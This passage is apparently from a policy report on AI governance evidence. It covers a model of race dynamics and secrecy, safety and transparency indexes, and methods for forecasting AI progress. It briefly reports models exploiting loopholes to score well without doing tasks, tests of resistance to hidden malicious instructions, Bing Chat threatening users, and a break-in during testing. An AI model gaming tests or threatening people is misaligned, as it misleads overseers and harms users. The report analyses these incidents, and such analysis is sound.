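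Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Suppose both are completely safe. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, which also costs it 0.005. It gains nothing, so both teams stay completely safe and the risk of disaster is zero.
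- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The best choice is a safety level of half that capability, because a stronger team is more likely to win anyway and can afford more care. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the risk is 1/3.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, its rival could win by dropping all precautions. Averaged over every possible lead, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

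Suppose the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25%. If both are public, the leader sees that it is only 0.3 ahead, and the risk rises to 70%. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.4, publishing both figures reduces the risk from 25% to zero, because the leader sees that it has plenty of time.

The same formulas give the risk for five teams.

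| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, secrecy hardly helps. When teams are less hostile, secrecy can even increase the risk. With two teams and both *e* and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure *e* or µ for real companies.

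Later models have qualified the result. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied races in which the stronger performer usually, but not always, wins. They found that information about rivals can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on whether the rivals turn out to be close together or far apart, and that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. The Anh Han and colleagues modelled races over many rounds and found that teams gain more from skipping precautions when they expect the race to be short.

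In the original model, the safest case is when teams don't know even their own capability. That isn't possible for companies that constantly test their AI models, and they also learn a lot about their rivals from released products. The realistic choice is how much they should find out about each other's unreleased models. The original model gives some reason for caution about this when the leaders are close, but no reason to withhold the information from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

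### Who should know what

The public should get the facts people need to judge a company, as long as those facts don't help rivals develop AI faster. These include its safety framework, a general account of its internal safeguards, serious incidents once the company has fixed the weakness, and auditors' conclusions. Publishing them might slightly reduce the pressure to race, because a company that sees its rivals taking precautions has less reason to skip its own.

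Auditors need evidence such as raw transcripts, monitoring systems, training code and private interviews with staff, because a summary isn't enough to check a company's claims. Most of this evidence would be risky to publish. The company shouldn't be able to choose the sample auditors see, as OpenAI did at first.

Governments should receive incident reports within days, test results for unreleased models, figures on compute and automated research, and the full text of audits. Only they can order a company to stop, and they need the evidence before a release. But governments also leak, and hackers target them, so a regulator shouldn't collect model weights or the design of a monitor when an auditor's verdict would be enough.

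The hardest decision is who should be told how fast AI is improving inside the companies. Voters have a strong interest in knowing, but so do rivals, and in the model this kind of information makes a close race more dangerous. Publishing an industry-wide average would hide less than it seems to, because with only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly, and with four, each could work out the average of the other three. A regulator could instead publish each company's figures after a delay of perhaps six months. Rivals would then learn less from them about who is ahead, but the public could still see how quickly AI is improving.

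## Comparing developers by published scores

Few officials have time to read every developer's system cards, safety framework and court filings. Several organisations read them and publish indexes that grade or score each company. These indexes save officials a lot of work, but a company's ranking can depend as much on the publisher's choices as on the company's conduct.

The publisher first chooses indicators, which are specific questions about every company, such as whether it has a whistleblowing policy. Researchers then collect evidence, mostly from public documents, and usually let the companies add to or dispute it. Graders judge the evidence, and the publisher combines their judgments using weights, which determine how much each question counts. The surveys of AGI projects involved similar choices about coding, but for an index somebody must also decide which answers are good.

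### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It came out in July and was still the latest edition in early December.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
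| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

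The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and safety tests. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. A company can use the survey to describe a policy it hasn't published, and answering it is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors and governance specialists, then graded the companies on the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether reviewers agreed on a C or some gave As and others Fs.

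Anyone citing these grades should also give the numerical score, because some results were close to the cutoff. Each letter has a minimum score, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points while xAI missed a D- by 0.05. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have had a B- and xAI would have passed. The report is also inconsistent about OpenAI, which gets a C+ in the text but a C on the scorecard.

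The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely reveal this, and it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. When assessing whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation, which is weak evidence because staff may be afraid to complain.

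OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, narrowly ahead of Anthropic. The Hugging Face break-in happened a few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The grade may still have been right, because this domain covers what a company tests for and who checks the results, and barely measures whether the barriers around a test will hold. But an official who used the grade to decide which company's testing to inspect would have chosen badly.

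### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose an index scores two invented companies out of 100 on safety testing and on disclosure.

| | Testing | Disclosure | Equal weights | Testing counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 67 |
| Company B | 50 | 80 | 65 | 60 |

Company B scores higher if the two domains count equally, and Company A scores higher if testing counts double. They tie when testing gets four-sevenths of the weight, or about 57%. The right weighting depends on what the reader wants to know, not on any fact about either company.

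Anthropic scores higher than Meta in all six domains of the AI Safety Index, so it ranks higher however the domains are weighted. Different weights could reverse Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud, which has a better letter grade in governance and the same grade in every other domain. xAI's rank depends heavily on the current harms domain, where reviewers criticised it for the mass generation of sexual images, including images of minors. Without that domain, its average would be about level with those of Z.ai and Alibaba. A reader who cares about those victims will want to keep the domain in, but one who only wants to know about catastrophic risk might not.

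### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much companies disclose about their main models. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Each indicator is worth one point, so topics with more indicators count for more of the score. Twelve indicators cover how companies acquire data, and one covers whistleblowers.

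Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by nearly ten points. That increase is larger than the gap between Anthropic in fourth place and Amazon in sixth, so a company's willingness to contest its scores can affect its rank.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, though many reports give the 2025 figure as 40.

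Much of this fall came from a change in which companies the index covered. Nine companies were in both editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
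| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

The average for the nine companies scored both times fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49. That decline came entirely from Meta and Mistral, as the other seven rose by 1.6 points on average. The remaining 11 points of the 17-point fall in the overall average, nearly two-thirds, came from companies joining and leaving. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) averaged only 21.5.

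Stricter questions probably explain some of the remaining six points. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. In 2024 a company could get a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to improve. To measure the effect, somebody would have to re-score the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules, as the AGI surveyors did with their 2017 data.

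How the team got its information also changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports about themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. Companies' own reports averaged 54 points, and those written by the index team averaged 25. Companies can reveal new facts in their own reports, but those that refuse to write one may also be more secretive in general.

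Some declines remain in comparisons of one company's answers to the same question across years. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and the size of its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

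Other apparent declines are weaker evidence. Meta, for example, stopped disclosing how many chips it had used but published the total chip-hours, 7.38 million, which is arguably more useful for estimating training compute. Mistral lost a point because the model the team assessed in 2024 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its weights, and the one in 2025 wasn't. The evidence supports the conclusion that several important companies disclosed less, but not that transparency across the industry fell by 17 points.

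### Transparency and safety

A company's openness about its work is not a reliable measure of how safe that work is. The transparency index, for example, gives a company a point for stating how much water a training run used, regardless of the amount. IBM's score of 95 mainly shows that it is willing to disclose information. IBM also said that building its Granite 3 model cost only about $10 million, so it probably has fewer secrets that a frontier developer would want. Anthropic disclosed nothing that counted towards the transparency index's compute indicators, yet it came first in the AI Safety Index.

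The two indexes still rank the eight companies they share in a fairly similar order, partly because both rely on what companies publish. DeepSeek's rank differs the most, at fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety.

Testing the models gives a different picture again. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a set of tests that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, released in December. One measures how often models exploit loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text, so a single grade for Google would have missed a large difference between its models. (Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also heads OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it controls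 its own findings, but it would be good for someone without that connection to repeat the tests.)

### What a low score can mean

A low score may reflect poor practice. The best evidence that it does is a specific event or document, such as the harmful images in xAI's case or the agreement Meta has enforced to stop a former employee from criticising it.

A company that scores poorly may be doing the work without disclosing it. Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that the information they wanted was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that exact compute figures could help rivals work out its methods. Researchers can also miss information that companies have published. The team used an AI agent to search for information on six companies. It found something the researchers had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company, though it missed eight that they had found.

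A low score can also mean that the company doesn't share the publisher's values. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies partly on whether they have endorsed a statement that the institute organised in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company trying to build superintelligence will do badly on this indicator, however careful it is. The institute also gives existential safety a sixth of the total score, which readers may find too high or too low depending on how much they worry about extinction.

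An official can often tell these explanations apart by reading the evidence for the indicator and then asking the company, in confidence if necessary.

### Chinese and open-model developers

Chinese law requires AI companies to register algorithms and assess the security of some services before release, so a Chinese company may give information to regulators but publish little. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules and said they might partly explain why there are few voluntary pledges in China. Wan and colleagues, who all work in the US, acknowledge that some of their indicators may assume Western ways of overseeing companies.

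This is a reasonable defence on matters that Chinese law covers, such as labelling AI-generated content. It is weaker on catastrophic risk, because the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address frontier AI risks. Z.ai and Alibaba got some credit for the regulations they work under, but one reviewer called leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity".

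NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral mainly makes open models, and some of the indicators are harder for such companies to meet. One is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very difficult once people have the weights. But if removing the safeguards is dangerous, the low score reflects a real risk. Mistral also failed on governance, and publishing a whistleblowing policy is no harder for a company with open models.

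Open models let outsiders run their own tests, which partly makes up for missing documents. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Do indexes improve anything?

Stanford HAI argues that an index shows policymakers which kinds of secrecy are unlikely to end without a law. Indexes can also lead companies to disclose more. Companies taking part in the 2024 transparency index revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. By 2025 eight of the 13 companies had described how they protect model weights, and Wan and colleagues credit the index for some of those disclosures.

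Companies may also learn to tailor their disclosures to the graders. Nearly all of IBM's disclosures followed the format of the examples the index team had sent out. That makes them easier to compare, but it doesn't show that IBM changed its practices. Companies can decline to take part, too. One told the team that this sort of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that mainly serve businesses, but the three highest scorers were all such companies.

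Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), another comparison of 13 organisations, argues that public disclosure matters more as laws and voluntary commitments move information into confidential reports. This is a good reason to keep publishing indexes, but a regulator who receives the confidential reports should rely on them first.

### Using the scores

Officials can get more from the individual indicators than from the overall grades. The AI Safety Index shows that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework by June. An official can check in an afternoon whether this is still true and then write to the companies.

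Gaps that nearly all developers share are useful for deciding what a reporting law should require, because choosing a better developer won't fix them. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for their final training runs. None of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had run controlled experiments on how much its assessed flagship model could help people cause harm. Only OpenAI said how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing had finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

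A large difference in overall scores, such as Anthropic's 2.66 against xAI's 0.65, is a reasonable basis for deciding which company to question first, but a difference of a few tenths or a fall between two editions with different questions is not. Governments should not write the grades into law or use them to set penalties, because a private publisher can change its questions every year and a company can't properly appeal against the average of several confidential opinions.

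## Forecasting from what the projects show

An index describes what companies have already done, but an official writing a rule that takes effect in 2028 also needs some idea of what those companies will be able to build by then.

### Three ways to make a forecast

One way to forecast AGI is to extend the trend in what projects use, mainly computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the compute for training frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster also has to guess how much compute AGI would take. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model based its guesses partly on the human brain and gave a median date of around 2050.

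Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. A millionfold error in the estimated compute requirement would move the forecast date by less than nine years if training compute grows fivefold a year, or by about 20 years if growth slows to a doubling every year.

This method assumes that spending will keep rising and that extra compute will keep producing better models. If the cost of the largest training run tripled every year from $1 billion in 2026, the largest run in 2031 would need $243 billion in funding.

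Another way to forecast is to extend the trend in what models can do, such as the length of the tasks they complete. The forecaster doesn't need to know why models are improving, but has to assume that the trend will continue and that the tests resemble the work that matters.

The third way is to model how AI speeds up AI research. Forecasters who use it can predict a sudden acceleration, which people who extend steady trends will miss. But they have to make assumptions about how much a better model speeds up research and what could still slow it down. Most of the evidence on both points is internal to the AI companies.

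### Updating on an announcement

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2029. A leading company then announces that it is on course to do this. The official should ask how likely the company would be to say so if automation were coming, and how likely if it weren't. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a new probability:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

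A 20% chance that automation is coming is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose the announcement is 90% likely if automation is coming and 60% likely if it isn't, because companies like to sound confident. Dividing 90% by 60% gives a ratio of 1.5, and multiplying the old odds by that ratio gives new odds of 0.375. The new probability is 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%.

The official would learn more from an independent test. Suppose outside researchers give the company's best model some unpublished research projects, and it completes them. If this result is 70% likely when automation is coming and 20% likely when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, and the probability that automation is coming rises from 20% to 47%.

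With the same numbers, silence from the company would be stronger evidence than the announcement. Silence is 10% likely if automation is coming and 40% likely otherwise, so it would cut the probability of automation from 20% to 6%.

| Starting probability | After the announcement | After the test | After both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 16% | 22% |
| 20% | 27% | 47% | 57% |
| 50% | 60% | 78% | 84% |

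The last column multiplies the two ratios. This is only correct if, once we know whether automation is coming, the announcement doesn't help us predict the test result. Two reports from one source fail this condition. If the company's chief scientist repeats the announcement in an interview the next day, we would expect the interview whether or not the claim is true, so its ratio is about 1 and the probability stays at 27%. Multiplying by 1.5 a second time would wrongly give 36%. An official who multiplied by 1.5 for each of ten newspaper articles about the same announcement would reach 94% without learning anything beyond the announcement itself.

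Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Anthropic's staff surveys and its automation index measure different things, but both come from Anthropic. METR drew its own conclusions about Anthropic's progress but used the company's data. When two reports overlap like this, the second should get a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than it would get alone.

### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the most widely used measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

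From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Chan and colleagues, in their September paper on an intelligence explosion, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, and the AI Futures Project's estimate this spring was four to four and a half. The choice makes an enormous difference to a forecast. Starting from five hours in November 2025, the horizon in mid-2028 would be:

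| Doubling time | Horizon in mid-2028 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 110 hours, or just under three working weeks |
| 4 months | About 1,100 hours, or six months |
| 3 months | About 6,400 hours, or three years |

The tentative forecast that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 comes from this kind of extrapolation. It will hold only if the recent, faster trend continues for another year and a half.

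Nobody can check this properly, because the newest models complete nearly every task in the test, and the results can't show how far their abilities extend beyond those tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, since someone has to measure how long skilled people take to do them.

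METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent results by up to 20%. With a doubling time of three months, a 20% reduction delays a forecast by only about a month.

Even an accurate time horizon would be an imperfect guide to research. The tasks used to measure it are mainly software problems with clear scoring, and the 50% success rate it is based on is low. A company that couldn't tell which half of the work had failed would need people to check all of it.

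### What happens after full automation

In an intelligence explosion, years of AI progress would happen in months or less. Whether automating AI research would cause one depends partly on the returns to research effort, called *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes as long as the last, and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

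Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which software quality *A* improves at a rate of *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ. Here *E* is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). That growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

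The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied historical progress in three areas of AI research. Their averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes about two weeks, and all nine take 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

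If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, each doubling would instead take 23% longer than the last, and the ninth would take about two years.

Ho and Whitfill's data can't rule out the second case. Their central estimates of *r* are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range excludes values below 1.

The central estimates may also be biased, in either direction. Compute grew quickly over the period they cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which is a poor measure of effort at companies that keep their work private.

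Companies could narrow the range without publishing secrets about their models' design. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide R&D spending among people, experiments, and running AI systems that do research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also ask for the number of researchers by seniority and the training compute of models released since 2024. The compute figures would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also suggest asking managers, in a cheap survey, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

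### Has the acceleration become self-sustaining?

The calculation with *r* describes a future in which AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a self-sustaining acceleration has already started. They define this as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Their rough answer is that it hasn't started.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so a doubling of effort goes with a doubling of efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again. They put the threshold at about 15% more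 research effort per point.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and, as Anthropic's staff reported, made them four times as productive by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, productivity rose only about 4% per point. To reach 15% per point over the same 16 points, it would have had to rise nearly twelvefold. Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of that size in their October Slack polls, but with a newer internal model that was probably more than 16 points ahead.

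The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which would put the 9% estimate above it.

An average can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points raised productivity by a fifth, the last eight must have raised it 3.3-fold, or about 15% a point, to give a fourfold gain overall. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. Chan and colleagues cite their work and conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, so the two papers' conclusions differ less than their headline results do.

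An acceleration might also be narrow or brief. AI may get much better at tasks with quick, clear results, such as making code run faster, but improve slowly at choosing research directions. Amdahl's law applies here too. Once AI has made one stage of training very efficient, improving that stage further does almost nothing for training as a whole.

### The compute bottleneck

The strongest reason to doubt a rapid intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week, a million AI researchers can suggest more ideas than 1,000 human ones, but the company can still test only 100 a week. The extra researchers would help by choosing better experiments or designing ones that need less computing power.

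Economists frame this as whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model the two are substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier models, they are complements, and a shortage of chips would hold progress back.

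People disagree about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and smarter AI might help them predict more. But some improvements work well only at large scale, so a small test would miss them. A company could help settle this by telling a regulator how the size of its experiments has changed relative to its final training runs.

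Newer theory hasn't removed the need for this evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let the same chips do more research from those that let AI take over tasks only people could do. The distinction is useful, but the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those shortages would stop an intelligence explosion.

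Long training runs might also limit the pace. A run can take three months or more, so a company that wants several new generations a year would have to shorten its runs or keep improving the same model.

### Forecasters who disagree by twenty years

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute have reached very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 he moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In a survey by the institute in April and May 2026, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on short-term questions.

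The difference is larger than it looks, because the institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, so someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

Some of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's standard requires AI to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate AI research years before it was that good at law or teaching.

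The two groups also use project evidence differently. The AI Futures Project builds it into a model, with numbers for compute, time horizons and how much AI speeds up research. Anyone can see how changing one number moves the forecast date, but a wrong assumption about the feedback loop can affect the whole forecast. The institute collects individual judgments. Its panelists may know a lot about the companies, but each decides how much weight to give that knowledge, and the median doesn't show those weights. A panel is less exposed to a single modelling mistake, though it may react slowly to evidence that most of its members haven't followed.

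More evidence from the companies might not quickly bring people who disagree to the same view. In the table above, people who start at 5% and 50% and accept the same test result finish at 16% and 78%. A forecast about the research itself gives them a nearer question to debate. In August 2025 METR reported that experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the old rate should make both groups think a tripling more likely, but it doesn't settle the question because it covers one company and a different measure.

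### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Many of the predictions put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

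Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI's test results would improve. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict AI's performance on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Later models also improved faster than METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time.

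The institute now says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts have sometimes overestimated AI's near-term effect on real work. Before METR's 2025 experiment with programmers, experts in economics and machine learning predicted that AI would cut the time for each task by nearly 40%, but the programmers took longer with it. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's own figure was over 80%.

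These are a few well-known cases, and people remember surprising failures better than dull successes, but they suggest a correction officials could try. The forecast date for AI passing a test may need to move earlier, and the date for AI replacing the people who do the job may need to move later. Full automation of AI research is somewhere in between, because much of the work can be scored clearly but a company also has to reorganise around the results.

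### What the methods lack

Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence that forecasters use. They give the highest rating to compute trends, capital investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, and the lowest to specific dates for AGI.

| Method | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers on high-level machine intelligence | 2060, in 2022 | 2047, in 2023 |
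| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | About 2070, in 2020 | About 2033, in early 2026 |
| Models based on compute | About 2050, in 2020 | About 2030, in a 2025 analysis |

Sarma and colleagues consider the movement more convincing because several independent methods show it. But the people behind these forecasts read the same papers and react to the same new models, so counting the forecasts as three separate pieces of evidence repeats the mistake with the ten newspaper articles. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that people who share social networks can make the same errors.

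The high rating for investment has a similar problem. The companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest forecasts, and they may be spending because a rival is. The same belief or fear could explain both a company's forecast and its budget, so the budget may not be independent evidence for the forecast.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence but 2116 for the full automation of labour. An official who quotes only one of those dates will mislead people.

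The RAND review also finds that small teams built the most influential models and that no outsiders have systematically tried to reproduce them. Biological Anchors had thoughtful critics, but nobody had set up a rival programme to test its parameters. Other fields do this routinely for forecasts that matter as much. (The review has an unusual weakness of its own. Language models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, wrote most of its text, and the human researchers then checked and revised it.)

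Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, because forecasters can't get better at predicting AGI by waiting to see whether it arrives. The tournaments would show within a year or two whose methods work. One question might be whether AI will lead more than half of Anthropic's R&D work by August 2027, up from 26% a year earlier. The organisers should have outsiders check Anthropic's figure before they declare a winner.

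## Choosing a policy on this evidence

Forecasters with much the same evidence predict AGI anywhere from about 2030 to 2050 or later, and officials have to write rules before they know who is right. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. AI is improving faster than researchers can gather evidence about its effects. A government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

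The report deliberately recommends no policy. It says progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030, a range compatible with almost any decision.

### How much evidence is enough?

In a 2024 statement hosted by Stanford RegLab, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors warned that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the risks. A good argument for this view is that a law is hard to remove once companies have organised themselves around it, and it may target the wrong thing, as a law based on the 2020 AGI survey might have done.

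California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. This answers the crudest objection to evidence-based policy, that there can be no evidence of a new kind of disaster until it happens.

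a16z's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* argues for a stricter test, under which governments would depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of older computer systems. The publisher is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so we would expect it to oppose new rules whether or not they were justified. Asking about marginal risk is still sensible when a chatbot repeats what is already in a library. It helps less with the Hugging Face break-in, because no older computer system behaved like that.

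*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that the evidence is missing partly because companies control it. After Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. A government that waits for companies to produce evidence against themselves may wait a long time. The paper also points out that the 2024 statement didn't list the industry ties that five of its authors had.

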